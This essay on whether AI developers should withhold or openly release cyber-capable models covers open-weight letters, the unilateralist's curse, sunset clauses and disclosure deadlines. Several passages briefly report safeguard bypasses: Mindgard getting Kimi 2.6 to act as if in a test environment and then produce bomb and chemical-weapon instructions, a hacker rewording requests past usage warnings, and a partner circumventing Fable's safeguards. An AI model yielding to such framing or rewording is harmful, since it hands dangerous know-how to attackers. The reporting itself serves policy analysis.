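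In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, the security researcher Saxe goes further, arguing that policy should focus on helping defenders adopt AI faster, even if some attackers also gain access to the best closed models. Saxe recently co-founded a security company, according to ChinaTalk, so he stands to gain if defenders spend more on AI.

Amodei disputes the assumption that wide access favours defence. In biology, he argues, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years in the best case. He thinks tests before release should settle the question for each danger. His company, Anthropic, sells closed models and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the biology example does limit what anyone can infer from software, where defenders can often repair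 a flaw within days of finding it. Narayanan and Kapoor made their own claim conditional in 2025, when they called restrictions on automated flaw-finding counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed. By May 2026 they accepted that AI might change it.

### The July letter

Many companies supported the argument for balance. On 24 July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. It followed the release of Kimi K3, a powerful Chinese open-weight model, and reports that US officials were considering limits on such models. Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies as initial signatories. The number grew to 77 within three days, according to PPC Land, and to more than 270 by 3 August.

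The letter admits that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since nobody can control them after release. It argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks, and that more teams searching for flaws will find more of them. It adds that closed models can also fail or leak, in ways outsiders can't see.

Many signatories would profit from the policy they recommend. The State of AI observes that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models than if they all rent from five providers. Hugging Face and Lambert's company, Interconnects AI, also signed. Other signatures are harder to explain by self-interest alone. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reported that Google and OpenAI joined although they mostly sell closed models. Amazon, CrowdStrike, Microsoft and Nvidia also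 signed, and all four already had Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

A company can sign this letter and still withhold its models, because the letter opposes a government ban on open weights but does not specify what developers must release. OpenAI signed it in July and withheld GPT-6 Astra from the public in August. Anthropic did not sign, but Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated such a ban.

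### Risk without the means of defence

A small firm that runs its own booking system could not buy Mythos Preview to find flaws in its code before attackers do, and no Glasswing partner will scan that code. Attackers can search it for flaws once they can download GLM-5.3, and a criminal may get a similar tool some other way before then. The firm bears part of the risk that these models create, but another company decided, without consulting it, that it could not be trusted with a tool for reducing that risk.

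Kapoor and colleagues object to closed models partly because their developers alone decide what uses are acceptable, while an open model lets other people set different limits. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* calls the approach to restricting Mythos excessive and probably bad for security in the long run. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue from liberty that restricting release burdens people who have harmed nobody in order to stop a few who might. Their argument is directed at governments, which need a justification that reasonable citizens can accept. It applies less directly to a company that declines to sell something, but the decision is less private than it first appeared, because the US government took part in suspending Mythos 5 and later in vetting its most trusted users.

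Defenders of restriction can answer that a developer may give more vetted users access without releasing the model to everyone, as Anthropic did with its October tiers. A security contractor working for the owner of the booking system might qualify for one of those tiers even if the owner does not.

Equal access would not give everyone equal protection. An immediate open release would help criminals at once, while hospitals and others that struggle to adopt such tools would gain little. Saxe replies that security vendors will build products for these customers, but he also says that those products mostly don't exist yet. Restricted access is most unfair to competent defenders whom the developer has not yet vetted, and the developer can address that without an open release.

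### Releases that nobody can withdraw

Some supporters of release would rather wait for evidence of harm before restricting anything. A May 2026 Lawfare article questioned whether limiting new models to a White House-approved group for 90 days would achieve much. It suggested that the government first learn how many flaws each new model uncovers, how serious they are and whether vendors fix them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* distinguishes dangers that stay hidden until it is too late, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI, from criminal hacking, which it says does limited damage that society can see and respond to.

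A developer that wrongly withholds a model can correct the mistake the next day, but one that wrongly releases the weights can't take them back. That is usually a strong reason for caution. It is weaker here because, if an open equivalent was coming within five months anyway, publishing Mythos Preview in April would have brought those exploit skills forward by less than half a year.

But weights contain everything a model can do, so a developer who releases a model because its hacking skills are already common also releases whatever it can do in chemistry and other fields. That includes abilities that no other open model has and that the developer may not have noticed. *Beyond the Binary* warns that, without systematic testing, people may not discover until after a model's release that it has crossed a dangerous threshold. In a small example reported by CBS News, Mindgard, a company that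 sells protection for AI systems, bypassed the safeguards of the open-weight model Kimi 2.6 by getting it to respond as if it were running in a test environment. According to Mindgard, the model then produced instructions for bombs and chemical weapons.

A developer can avoid this permanence by selling the full capability to everyone as a hosted service, without vetting, and closing the accounts of people who abuse it. Anthropic says it has banned accounts whose use of Claude could have supported work on biological weapons. But this method depends on the developer noticing the abuse. In more than 1,000 sessions, the hacker in Addis Ababa set off one usage warning from GPT-5.2 and nine from Opus 4.5, and each time he reworded his request and carried on.

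## The case for withholding whatever others do

Some people think a developer is not justified in releasing a dangerous capability just because a rival will soon publish it. For them, news of the rival's release changes much less than it does for supporters of delay, who see a reason to hurry with repairs, or supporters of release, who see a reason to stop withholding. The case for continuing to withhold consists largely of objections to the argument that a developer's own act makes no difference if the harm will happen anyway.

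### "If I don't, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), imagines a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but correctly says that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that this defence would excuse almost anything, since someone will always apply to be a hired killer or a torturer for the police.

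Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, still find the defence hard to refute. As Kagan (2011) describes the problem in *Do I Make a Difference?*, consequentialism condemns an act only when it makes a difference, so it seems to give no reason to condemn any one of many acts that together do great harm. Glover doesn't think it helps to ask "what if everyone did that?", because a full description of the scientist's act includes the substitute waiting to replace him. If every scientist with a waiting substitute took such a job, the result would be the same as if they had all refused.

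Glover does reject the argument when many people each add a little harm. In his example, 100 armed bandits raid a village and each eats one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, telling himself that no villager could notice the loss of a single bean. The villagers end up just as hungry as before. Glover concludes that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. The same reasoning applies to a series of developers who each release a model only slightly more dangerous than the last.

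Politicians often use the scientist's defence to justify arms sales. After Hong Kong's police fired British tear gas at democracy protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said they could have bought it from the United States. The Trump administration made the same argument in 2019, when lawmakers voted to suspend arms transfers to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Analysts at the Stimson Center think the argument exaggerates the risks of refusing to sell.

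Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument and doubts that sellers often know enough to use it. Besides knowing that another supplier exists, the seller must know how much that supplier would provide, when, and at what price, because a cheaper sale leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. Buyers usually choose a supplier for some advantage, so Christensen thinks a seller should presume that the sale makes a difference unless evidence shows otherwise. He adds that a government which licenses unlimited sales, as Britain did for Hong Kong in 2015, cannot plausibly claim to know that they change nothing. An open-weight release also sets no limit on supply.

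### What a rival's release replaces

Suppose that attackers with a certain capability use it to do 10 units of harm a month, and that a developer could publish it at the start of April. The table shows the total harm over the following year, depending on what a rival publishes and when.

| Rival's release | Harm if the developer withholds | Harm if the developer publishes in April | Extra harm from publishing |
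|---|---|---|---|
| Same capability, April | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Weaker version (6 units a month), April | 72 | 120 | 48 |
| Same capability, September | 70 | 120 | 50 |
| Weaker version, September | 42 | 120 | 78 |

The argument that "it makes no difference" holds only in the first row, where the rival fully replaces the developer's release. In the third row, attackers will have the capability from September whatever the developer does, but publishing in April still causes five months of extra harm. Claude Mythos Preview falls between the last two rows, because GLM-5.3 arrived almost five months later and matched it only on some exploit tests.

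These numbers hold only if attacks continue at a steady rate. If attackers had a fixed set of victims, some of the 50 extra units would be attacks that would have happened in the autumn anyway. Even then, a victim attacked in April would lose the chance to repair the flaw over the summer. The table also leaves out the benefits of an early release, which the developer would have to weigh against the harm.

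It can be hard to tell when existing models only partly replace a new one. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested the larger one on practical biology questions relevant to weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model and that other open models did about as well. OpenAI still concluded in its report that the release could add new biological capabilities.

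The developer also has to decide before it knows what its rivals will do. Christensen describes an exporter who sells weapons despite evidence that no one else is offering them, and later discovers that other suppliers were. The sale turned out to make no difference, but the exporter acted wrongly given the evidence at the time. In April 2026 nobody could have known that GLM-5.3 would appear in August, so its appearance would not have excused releasing Mythos Preview in April.

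### The most optimistic developer decides

The rival's release may itself be a mistake, and a mistake becomes more likely as more developers have the capability. Suppose five developers could each publish it, and each decides independently whether publication would do more good than harm. In fact it would do more harm, and each developer has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

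**1 − (1 − 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.41, or about 41 per cent.**

If each of ten developers independently has a 10 per cent chance of releasing a capability, the chance that at least one will release it is about 65 per cent. One release is enough to give everyone the capability, so the most optimistic developer decides for all of them.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this effect the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their model, it occurs even though everyone wants the common good and people underestimate the value of acting as often as they overestimate it. The effect resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value.

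The 41 per cent figure depends on the developers making mistakes independently. Real developers use many of the same tests and may misread them in the same way, which would bring the figure closer to 10 per cent. But the model does not include competition for customers, which gives each developer a reason to judge its own release safe.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which anyone who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to remove the group's bias if everyone else did the same. The parties can first share their evidence and reasoning. If they can't communicate, each can ask how good the release would look if everyone else thought it a bad idea, and lower its own estimate accordingly. In one worked example, where the errors have a standard deviation of 1, each of two parties should act only if it estimates the value at more than 0.54.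 With four parties, the threshold rises to 1. The forum post *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed* stresses that the unilateralist's curse is not a flaw of agents as such, since rational agents can allow for it.

The parties can also keep their own opinions and let the group decide. A majority vote among the five developers would go wrong only if at least three made the mistake, and the probability of that is less than 1 per cent. A developer that can't arrange a vote can imagine one and publish only if it expects most of the others to agree.

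Suppose one of the five is determined to publish in September and the other three would withhold. A developer that expects this rival to overtake it should still count the rival as only one vote, and not treat its determination to publish as the group's permission. An earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas 2013) suggests that a party which will go ahead whatever the result should perhaps have no vote, because it isn't prepared to make the sacrifice it expects of the others.

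A rival's expected release still reduces the harm a developer would add by releasing earlier. Releasing in April would add 120 units of harm over the year if no rival were going to publish, but only 50 if a rival will release in September. The developer should include this reduction in its estimate, then apply the same caution to the remaining harm. Once the rival has published the same capability, other developers can no longer prevent its release, and the principle gives them much less reason to keep withholding it.

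The 2013 draft also discusses some awkward consequences of the principle. The principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, and that Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, since most people with access to them would have voted against leaking them. It could help a criminal cartel stay together. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, relies on Bostrom and colleagues' admission that the historical record does not clearly support conformity.

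The cartel example is uncomfortably close to AI. If five companies vote to keep a capability to themselves, the firms and researchers who need it have no vote, and neither do the people attackers might harm with it. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving everyone affected a vote, but leave the question open. The case for caution is still stronger for open weights than for most of the historical examples, because nobody can recall the weights after a mistake.

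### Making the capability harder to spread

The principle of conformity relies on restraint by every developer. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang propose instead to limit what dangerous people can obtain. Their non-proliferation programme aims to keep AI that could help build biological weapons or attack infrastructure away from terrorists and small pariah states, much as governments control enriched uranium.

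The programme begins with controls on advanced AI chips. Sellers would need a licence that identifies the chips, the recipient and any planned transfers, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Cameras designed to reveal tampering could help, as could software on the chips that reports their location. Hendrycks and colleagues focus on chips because they are physical objects that officials can track, and because they find that the computing power used to train a model correlates very closely with its performance.

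Developers would also protect model weights from hackers and disloyal staff. They would build in safeguards against misuse and check who their customers are. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to how synthetic DNA companies refuse orders for known pathogens.

This programme would make withholding more effective. If controls delayed the rival's release from September until the following April, withholding would prevent all 120 units of harm in that year. Toner's objection about falling costs still applies. Even if the controls worked against terrorists, they would not necessarily stop an established company from publishing its own model. Z.ai chose to publish GLM-5.3, so better protection against theft would not have prevented its release.

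Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect rival states to give up powerful AI voluntarily. They think the threat of sabotage will deter states from the most dangerous projects, and that all governments have an interest in keeping such tools from terrorists. That shared interest might persuade China to restrict open-weight releases, but it did not stop Z.ai from making one. Zhang notes that government bodies have recognised restrictions on open-weight releases as a powerful safeguard but have not said clearly when they would impose them. Until they do, a developer that withholds a model gives up the benefits of releasing it without much assurance that others will follow.

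### Clean hands and other people's losses

In his Nobel lecture, Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn said that lies might come into the world, and even rule it, but not through him. Glover calls this the Solzhenitsyn principle, and objects that following it may keep a person's hands clean while other people suffer the consequences. Glover discusses Bernard Williams's story of a traveller who finds soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. They offer to free nineteen if he shoots one himself. If he refuses in order to preserve his integrity, nineteen more people die.

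Withholding an AI model hurts the people who would have used it. The open letter that Microsoft and other companies signed says that open weights let customers control their own data, adapt models to their needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns that keeping the best models behind paywalls could create "a new form of digital feudalism". People who still can't use the withheld model when a rival releases its own may turn to the rival's, which may have weaker safeguards.

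The strength of this objection depends on the date. In the third row of the table, withholding from April to August prevents 50 units of harm, so the developer is protecting other people as well as its conscience. From September, withholding prevents no harm, and any benefits users lose are a pure loss.

Defenders of withholding can reply that it is wrong to take part in a harm even when refusing would not prevent it. Christensen borrows a version of Williams's story from the philosopher Victor Tadros. In it, the soldiers will kill one captive whatever happens, but they offer the traveller some jellybeans if he does it for them. Accepting would leave the captive no worse off, but it seems plainly wrong. Christensen suggests that an arms seller who relies on the inconsequence argument does something similar, by treating the victims' helplessness as a chance to make money.

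This reply doesn't fit a general AI release very well, because most customers want the model for honest work and the developer's profits don't depend on anyone misusing it. Christensen acknowledges that arms exporters, too, may foresee harm without intending it. The reply is more convincing when a developer sells exploit-writing tools to customers it has good reason to suspect.

Christensen also separates exporters who would sell only if the sale made no difference from those who would sell regardless. The same distinction helps to judge a developer that cites its rivals' plans to justify releasing a model. Those plans are an excuse if the developer would have released the model even without rivals.

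A developer's choice also influences other developers, and Glover's answer to the weapons scientist relies mainly on such side effects. A scientist who takes the job makes the work look more respectable to colleagues, while one who refuses on principle helps a little to discredit it. The effect may be tiny for an unknown scientist but large for someone as famous as Bertrand Russell. Only a few companies lead in AI, and their competitors watch them closely, so each has far more influence than an ordinary scientist.

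Developers consider what others have released when deciding whether to release a capability themselves. AI Frontiers reports that OpenAI approved gpt-oss partly because it was behind the best closed models, and some developers' safety policies allow them to loosen safeguards after a rival's release. Glover describes spirals in which each act makes similar acts more likely, and releases could work this way. A company that releases a capability others are withholding also makes restraint more expensive for them, because they may lose customers to it.

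There is less evidence that one developer's restraint leads others to hold back. When Z.ai briefly withheld the weights of GLM-5.3, it borrowed American developers' term "trusted access", so it may have been following their example. But it may also have needed the time for its own tests, and it later published the weights. Zhang doubts that a single company can resist competitive pressure for long.

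Glover would not tell every developer to withhold a capability no matter what others do. He thinks side effects usually give the scientist good reason to refuse the job, but he can imagine that they would not if the scientist had little influence, a large family and no other prospect of work. A leading AI company that refuses to follow a rival's release has more influence than that scientist and can better afford the loss. It may persuade others to be more careful with their next models, but in the meantime people who would have used the withheld model have to do without it.

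## The case for restrictions that end on a set date

Supporters of delay expect a restriction to end once defenders have had a head start, but so far the developer has usually decided when that is. Anthropic tied general release to better safeguards, which left the timing up to Anthropic, while Z.ai set itself a two-week limit for GLM-5.3 and then published the weights. Some people would make commitments like Z.ai's compulsory. They think a capability restriction is fair only if it includes an end date, and that anyone who wants more time should have to argue for it.

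### Who should have to argue for more time

The reason for a restriction weakens as defenders repair their software, so a restriction with no set end can outlast it.

Some parties would benefit if a temporary restriction were extended. Security companies with early access would keep their lead over competitors. The developer would avoid the embarrassment of seeing its model used in an attack, and a government that approves the model's users would keep its influence over every company that wants approval. These parties also hold most of the evidence about whether defenders have finished their work, while the excluded firms can see very little of it. It therefore seems fair to put the burden of proof on those who want an extension.

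Each restricted capability may reach the public within months as rivals catch up, but without an end date a developer could keep restricting its newest one indefinitely. Anthropic has kept a restricted tier through four models since April, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. An end date attached to a model's name would do little, since the developer could replace the model. The date would have to apply to a capability, such as writing working browser exploits, or to the access programme itself.

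### What happens if nobody acts

Under automatic expiry, the restriction ends on a set date and nobody can extend it. A sunset clause also ends the restriction on a set date, but someone with authority can renew it. Under periodic review, the restriction continues unless the reviewer ends it. A late or superficial review therefore favours whoever already has access, so periodic review doesn't really shift the burden of proof.

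In *Temporary Legislation*, Gersen (2007) argues that whether a law expires or continues by default matters a great deal. Legislators can always repeal a permanent law or extend a temporary one, but passing either measure takes a lot of effort. He traces the argument to Alexander Hamilton, who defended the US Constitution's two-year limit on military funding. Hamilton thought the limit would force legislators to reconsider the army regularly and vote on it in front of their constituents, and would give the opposition a chance each time to warn the public. Gersen is not wholly convinced, because temporary laws may be easier to pass than permanent ones and legislators may examine them less carefully at renewal.

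His better argument is that legislators responding to a new risk are likely to misjudge it, especially just after a shock, and that deciding in stages gives them time to learn more and lets the shock fade. He thinks a permanent law is better if the first decision is likely to be right. Anthropic's decision in April fits the case for deciding in stages well, since nobody had much experience with models like Mythos Preview.

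Gersen points out that short terms mean repeating the work of renewing a law often, while people affected by a distant deadline will behave as if the law were permanent. For a capability that others may match in five months, even a deadline one year away is distant. He also notes that legislators may gain more from a series of short deals with interest groups than from one long deal. A developer that renewed its partners' exclusive access every three months could likewise ask them for something at each renewal.

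Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, argues that sunset provisions don't tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. The history of sunset laws in US states gives her some support. In the late 1970s many states adopted laws requiring regular reviews of their agencies. Gersen reports that the laws quickly fell out of favour because the reviews cost a lot and seemed to achieve little.

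### The PATRIOT Act's expiring powers

The best-known test is the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the US government's surveillance powers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. President Bush signed it on 26 October that year, after little debate, according to the Electronic Privacy Information Center. Several of the new powers were to end on 31 December 2005, but most of the Act's more than 150 provisions had no end date.

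The deadline did make Congress look at the powers again. The Center for Democracy and Technology lists six committee hearings between 19 April and 24 May 2005. It is less clear whether the hearings changed many minds. That December, a Republican senator complained in a speech (Congressional Record, 2005) that proposing to renew the powers unchanged showed a lack of serious reflection.

Congress missed the deadline for renewing the expiring powers, gave itself three more months, and finished in March 2006. Lawfare's *The Virtue of Sunsets?* recounts that it made all but three of the powers permanent. The three covered orders for business records, wiretaps that follow a suspect from one phone to another, and surveillance of "lone wolf" suspects with no known foreign backers. When these came up for renewal at the end of 2009, Congress again missed the deadline. It put a two-month extension into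 a defence spending bill, then renewed all three for a year without changes.

Congress kept renewing the powers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using the business-records power to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress ended that practice when it renewed the powers in 2015. In March 2020 the House and Senate could not agree on another extension, and the three powers lapsed, more than fourteen years after the original deadline.

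This record partly supports both sides. Snowden supplied the information that changed the law in 2015, as Kysar's argument would suggest, but the deadline meant Congress had to vote on the law. Laws with end dates are not always renewed. Gersen mentions the federal ban on certain assault weapons, which lapsed after ten years despite proposals to make it permanent.

*The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (Oh, 2015) offers an explanation for such differences. In its model, renewal depends on whether key legislators can accept the permanent policy that will apply if the temporary one ends. Similarly, a developer that fears full public release could renew its restriction every time, however weak the case, if such a release is the only alternative. It is more likely to let the restriction end if the next step is milder, such as admitting any organisation whose identity it can verify.

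### Ninety days for a software flaw

Security researchers use deadlines that don't depend on a vote. When they report a flaw privately to a program's maker, they also set a fixed period, commonly 90 days, after which they publish the details even if the maker hasn't fixed it. Publication can help attackers, but researchers adopted deadlines because software makers used to take so long to fix flaws. Researchers at Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in its own and other companies' software, had let makers choose the publication date for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed.

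Arora, Telang and Xu model the choice of deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). A public body decides how long to protect a software maker from disclosure of a flaw, and the maker decides when to release its fix. Attacks hurt users more than they hurt the maker, so a maker that sets its own schedule typically takes longer than is best for society. The public body can get the fix released sooner by shortening the protected period. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that giving the maker more time does not always produce a better fix.

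A much simplified version shows how the incentive works. Suppose that finishing a fix in *t* days costs the maker *a/t*, because speed is expensive, and that users lose one unit for every day they wait. The total cost is

**a/t + t**

which is lowest when *t* = √*a*. A maker that bears only a quarter of its users' losses will minimise *a/t* + *t*/4 instead, and take twice as long. If 45 days would be best, it takes 90, and its users lose 90 units.

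Suppose the finder will publish on day 45. The maker will meet that deadline only if publication makes the daily loss at least four times as large, because the maker still bears only a quarter of it. If publication doubles the loss, the maker takes about 64 days and users lose about 82 units, slightly fewer than with no deadline. But some makers can't go faster, such as an unpaid volunteer with a hundred reports waiting. The volunteer still takes 90 days, and users lose 135 units. A deadline therefore works best on a company that could already have moved faster.

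Most of the companies Project Zero deals with could apparently fix a security flaw before a set deadline. On a policy page last updated in July 2025, Google Project Zero (2019) counted 2,131 flaws with a 90-day deadline, of which it had published only 95 without a fix. Its figure of 95.5 per cent "fixed under deadline" is a little generous, because it includes fixes that came in a 14-day grace period. Since that period began in 2015, makers had fixed about 85 per cent within the original 90 days. One company responded 40 per cent faster over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. Google had extended only 10 of 2,103 deadlines, including 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors.

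Project Zero is judging its own policy, and it has no comparison group of similar flaws without deadlines. It also acknowledges that some makers fix the flaws it reports before those reported by other researchers. Still, the difference from the earlier decade is large.

An AI developer with a restricted model is roughly in the position of someone who has found a software flaw, since both have something dangerous and must choose when others get it. The two cases differ in what happens after the deadline. When Project Zero publishes an unfixed flaw, one company can repair it and usually does so soon. No single fix makes a model that finds flaws harmless, so after its release thousands of companies have to repair whatever it can find in their software.

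### Why the periods are shrinking

Until November 2026, Google Project Zero usually waited 30 days after a fix appeared before disclosing a bug, so that users could install the fix. Under its *90+30 policy*, a fix on day 47 meant disclosure on day 77. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), the team has dropped the extra 30 days and will disclose bugs 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, with that period shrinking to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

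Project Zero's reasons all concern language models. Several people, including attackers, are now more likely to find the same flaw while the maker is still fixing it, and attackers can turn a published fix into an exploit almost at once. Project Zero also now finds several flaws a week in programs where it used to find a few a year, so it has no time to negotiate each deadline. This lack of time favours automatic expiry, because a rule that allows renewals needs someone to consider them.

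Anthropic made a similar change a few days later. For flaws that its models find and that it reports from 1 January 2027, it will allow 30 days if they are serious and 45 if they are not, reports Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic explained that its old policy had assumed slow fixes and a low chance that anyone else would find the same flaw. Google's *Expanding Transparency* gives some evidence that this chance has risen: the company now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports of flaws as in 2023. (Part of that may simply reflect a larger number of reports.)

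Software makers told Project Zero that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would "burn out and give up", according to ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*. Anthropic seems to share some of this worry. When it announced shorter deadlines, it gave maintainers 30 extra days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

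The 90-day disclosure period for software flaws was partly a guess about how long a flaw would stay secret. Anyone who sets an end date for a capability restriction has to guess how long rivals will take to match the capability, and may have to revise that guess just as sharply.

### The June export-control directive

The US government's restriction on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 shows what can happen when a restriction has no announced end. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for foreign nationals. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all customers (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Neither Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) nor Hindustan Times' *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow* mentions an end date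 or a condition for lifting the order.

Even the reason for the restriction is disputed. According to Gold, the government said that a trusted partner, which CNN learned was Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards that gave it Mythos-level capabilities. Anthropic answered that the technique was simple and that similar ones worked on other public models. Zafar (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that the government had never explained the controls. Outsiders who don't know why a restriction began can't judge whether the reason still applies.

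The order ended in two steps. On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 because "appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls entirely, citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He also said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on the release of Mythos, Fable and future models.

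The restriction ended after 18 days, apparently through both changed risks and negotiation. Even a 30-day sunset clause would not have ended it sooner, but it would have changed the bargaining, because Anthropic could have waited for the order to lapse and the government would have had to justify renewing it. As it was, a short restriction on two models was replaced by commitments that also cover future models.

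### Waiting for the date, and getting it wrong

One objection to a public end date is that attackers could prepare for it by listing targets in advance and starting work on the morning of the release. Project Zero faced a similar worry in July 2025, when it began a trial of announcing, within about a week of reporting a flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would expire (Willis, 2025). The team argued that attackers would learn little from such an announcement, since all complex software has flaws. That argument was more reassuring before a model could cheaply search the named product for them.

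An attacker who waits for a capability restriction to end loses targets as defenders repair them. A set date also lets hospitals and water companies know when they need to be ready. If the developer names no date, the protection can still end without warning when a rival releases an equivalent capability.

The objection that the date may be wrong is harder to answer. Had Anthropic set a 90-day limit on 7 April, its restriction on Mythos Preview would have ended on 6 July, about seven weeks before anyone could download GLM-5.3. A 180-day limit would have ended on 4 October, about five weeks after the download became available. If the date is too early, the developer can renew the restriction, but repeated renewals lead back to the habits Congress fell into. A rule could allow only one extension of fixed length, require published reasons, and give the decision to someone who doesn't profit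 from the exclusion. To correct a date that is too late, the rule would also need to let the restriction end early, for instance when others offer the same capability.

If ending a restriction on the set date turns out to be a mistake, the developer can close a hosted model again but can't recall published weights. The burden of proof should therefore fall on whoever wants to prolong a restriction on hosted access, but it is much less clear that a developer should have to publish weights merely because nobody has proved that doing so would be dangerous.

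## How soon others catch up, and in what

Anyone who sets an end date for a restriction is guessing at the lag, the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. Srinivas Mukkamala, who runs the security company Securin, told SC Media that what is at the frontier this month "is open-weight in a few weeks". Researchers who measured the lag in 2025 and 2026 found a longer one, between three and ten months. Their estimates differ partly because they tested different skills.

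### The published estimates

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into one general score. In October 2025, it found the best open-weight models about three months behind the best closed ones. For the first part of 2026, it put the average lag at four months, or eight points on that score, roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covered only computer security and used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, each on a particular skill such as cryptography or taking a program apart to see how it works. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest normally require ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model from June, did about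 as well as the best closed models released four months before it.

The other test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in which a model had to carry out a 32-step attack by itself. AISI thinks the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 completed about as many steps as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI's overall estimate of the lag is four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025.

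CAISI estimates GLM-5.3's lag at four months, while Barry found a lag of six to seven months. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports CAISI's figure. Barry used a separate security index, which Epoch AI built from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test the ability to build exploits. The table also includes two of CAISI's estimates for earlier models.

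| Published | Source | Method | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index | Best available since January | About 4 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI (2026) | General tests | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General and security tests | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months in general, 4 in security |
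| July 2026 | AISI | 70 short security tasks | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 and 5 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| September 2026 | CAISI, in The Straits Times | Security tests | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Security index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The same model can lag by different amounts in different subjects. CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as a closed model from December 2025, but about as good at security as one from February 2026. Epoch AI, however, found open models further behind in security than they are overall, so security skills may not always spread faster than others. Outside security, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

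A sudden jump by one closed model also makes the lag hard to calculate. Mythos Preview, for example, was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's security index. Suppose the best closed model scores 60 in February, a new one scores 100 in April, and an open model scores 65 in August. The first closed model to reach 65 appeared in April, so one analyst might say the open model is four months behind. Another might draw a straight line between the two closed models' scores, which passes 65 in February, and say the lag is almost six months.

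The first method would also put an open model that scored 99 in August four months behind, even though it would be far more capable than the one that scored 65. A lag of four months could therefore mean that GLM-5.3 nearly equals Mythos Preview, or that it is only slightly better than the closed models that came before.

It also matters which date the six to seven months are counted back from. Counting back from GLM-5.3's release in August gives January or February, when nobody outside Anthropic had seen Mythos Preview. Counting back from mid-October, when Epoch AI published its estimate, gives March or April, which would fit much better with the claim that GLM-5.3 has caught up with Mythos Preview.

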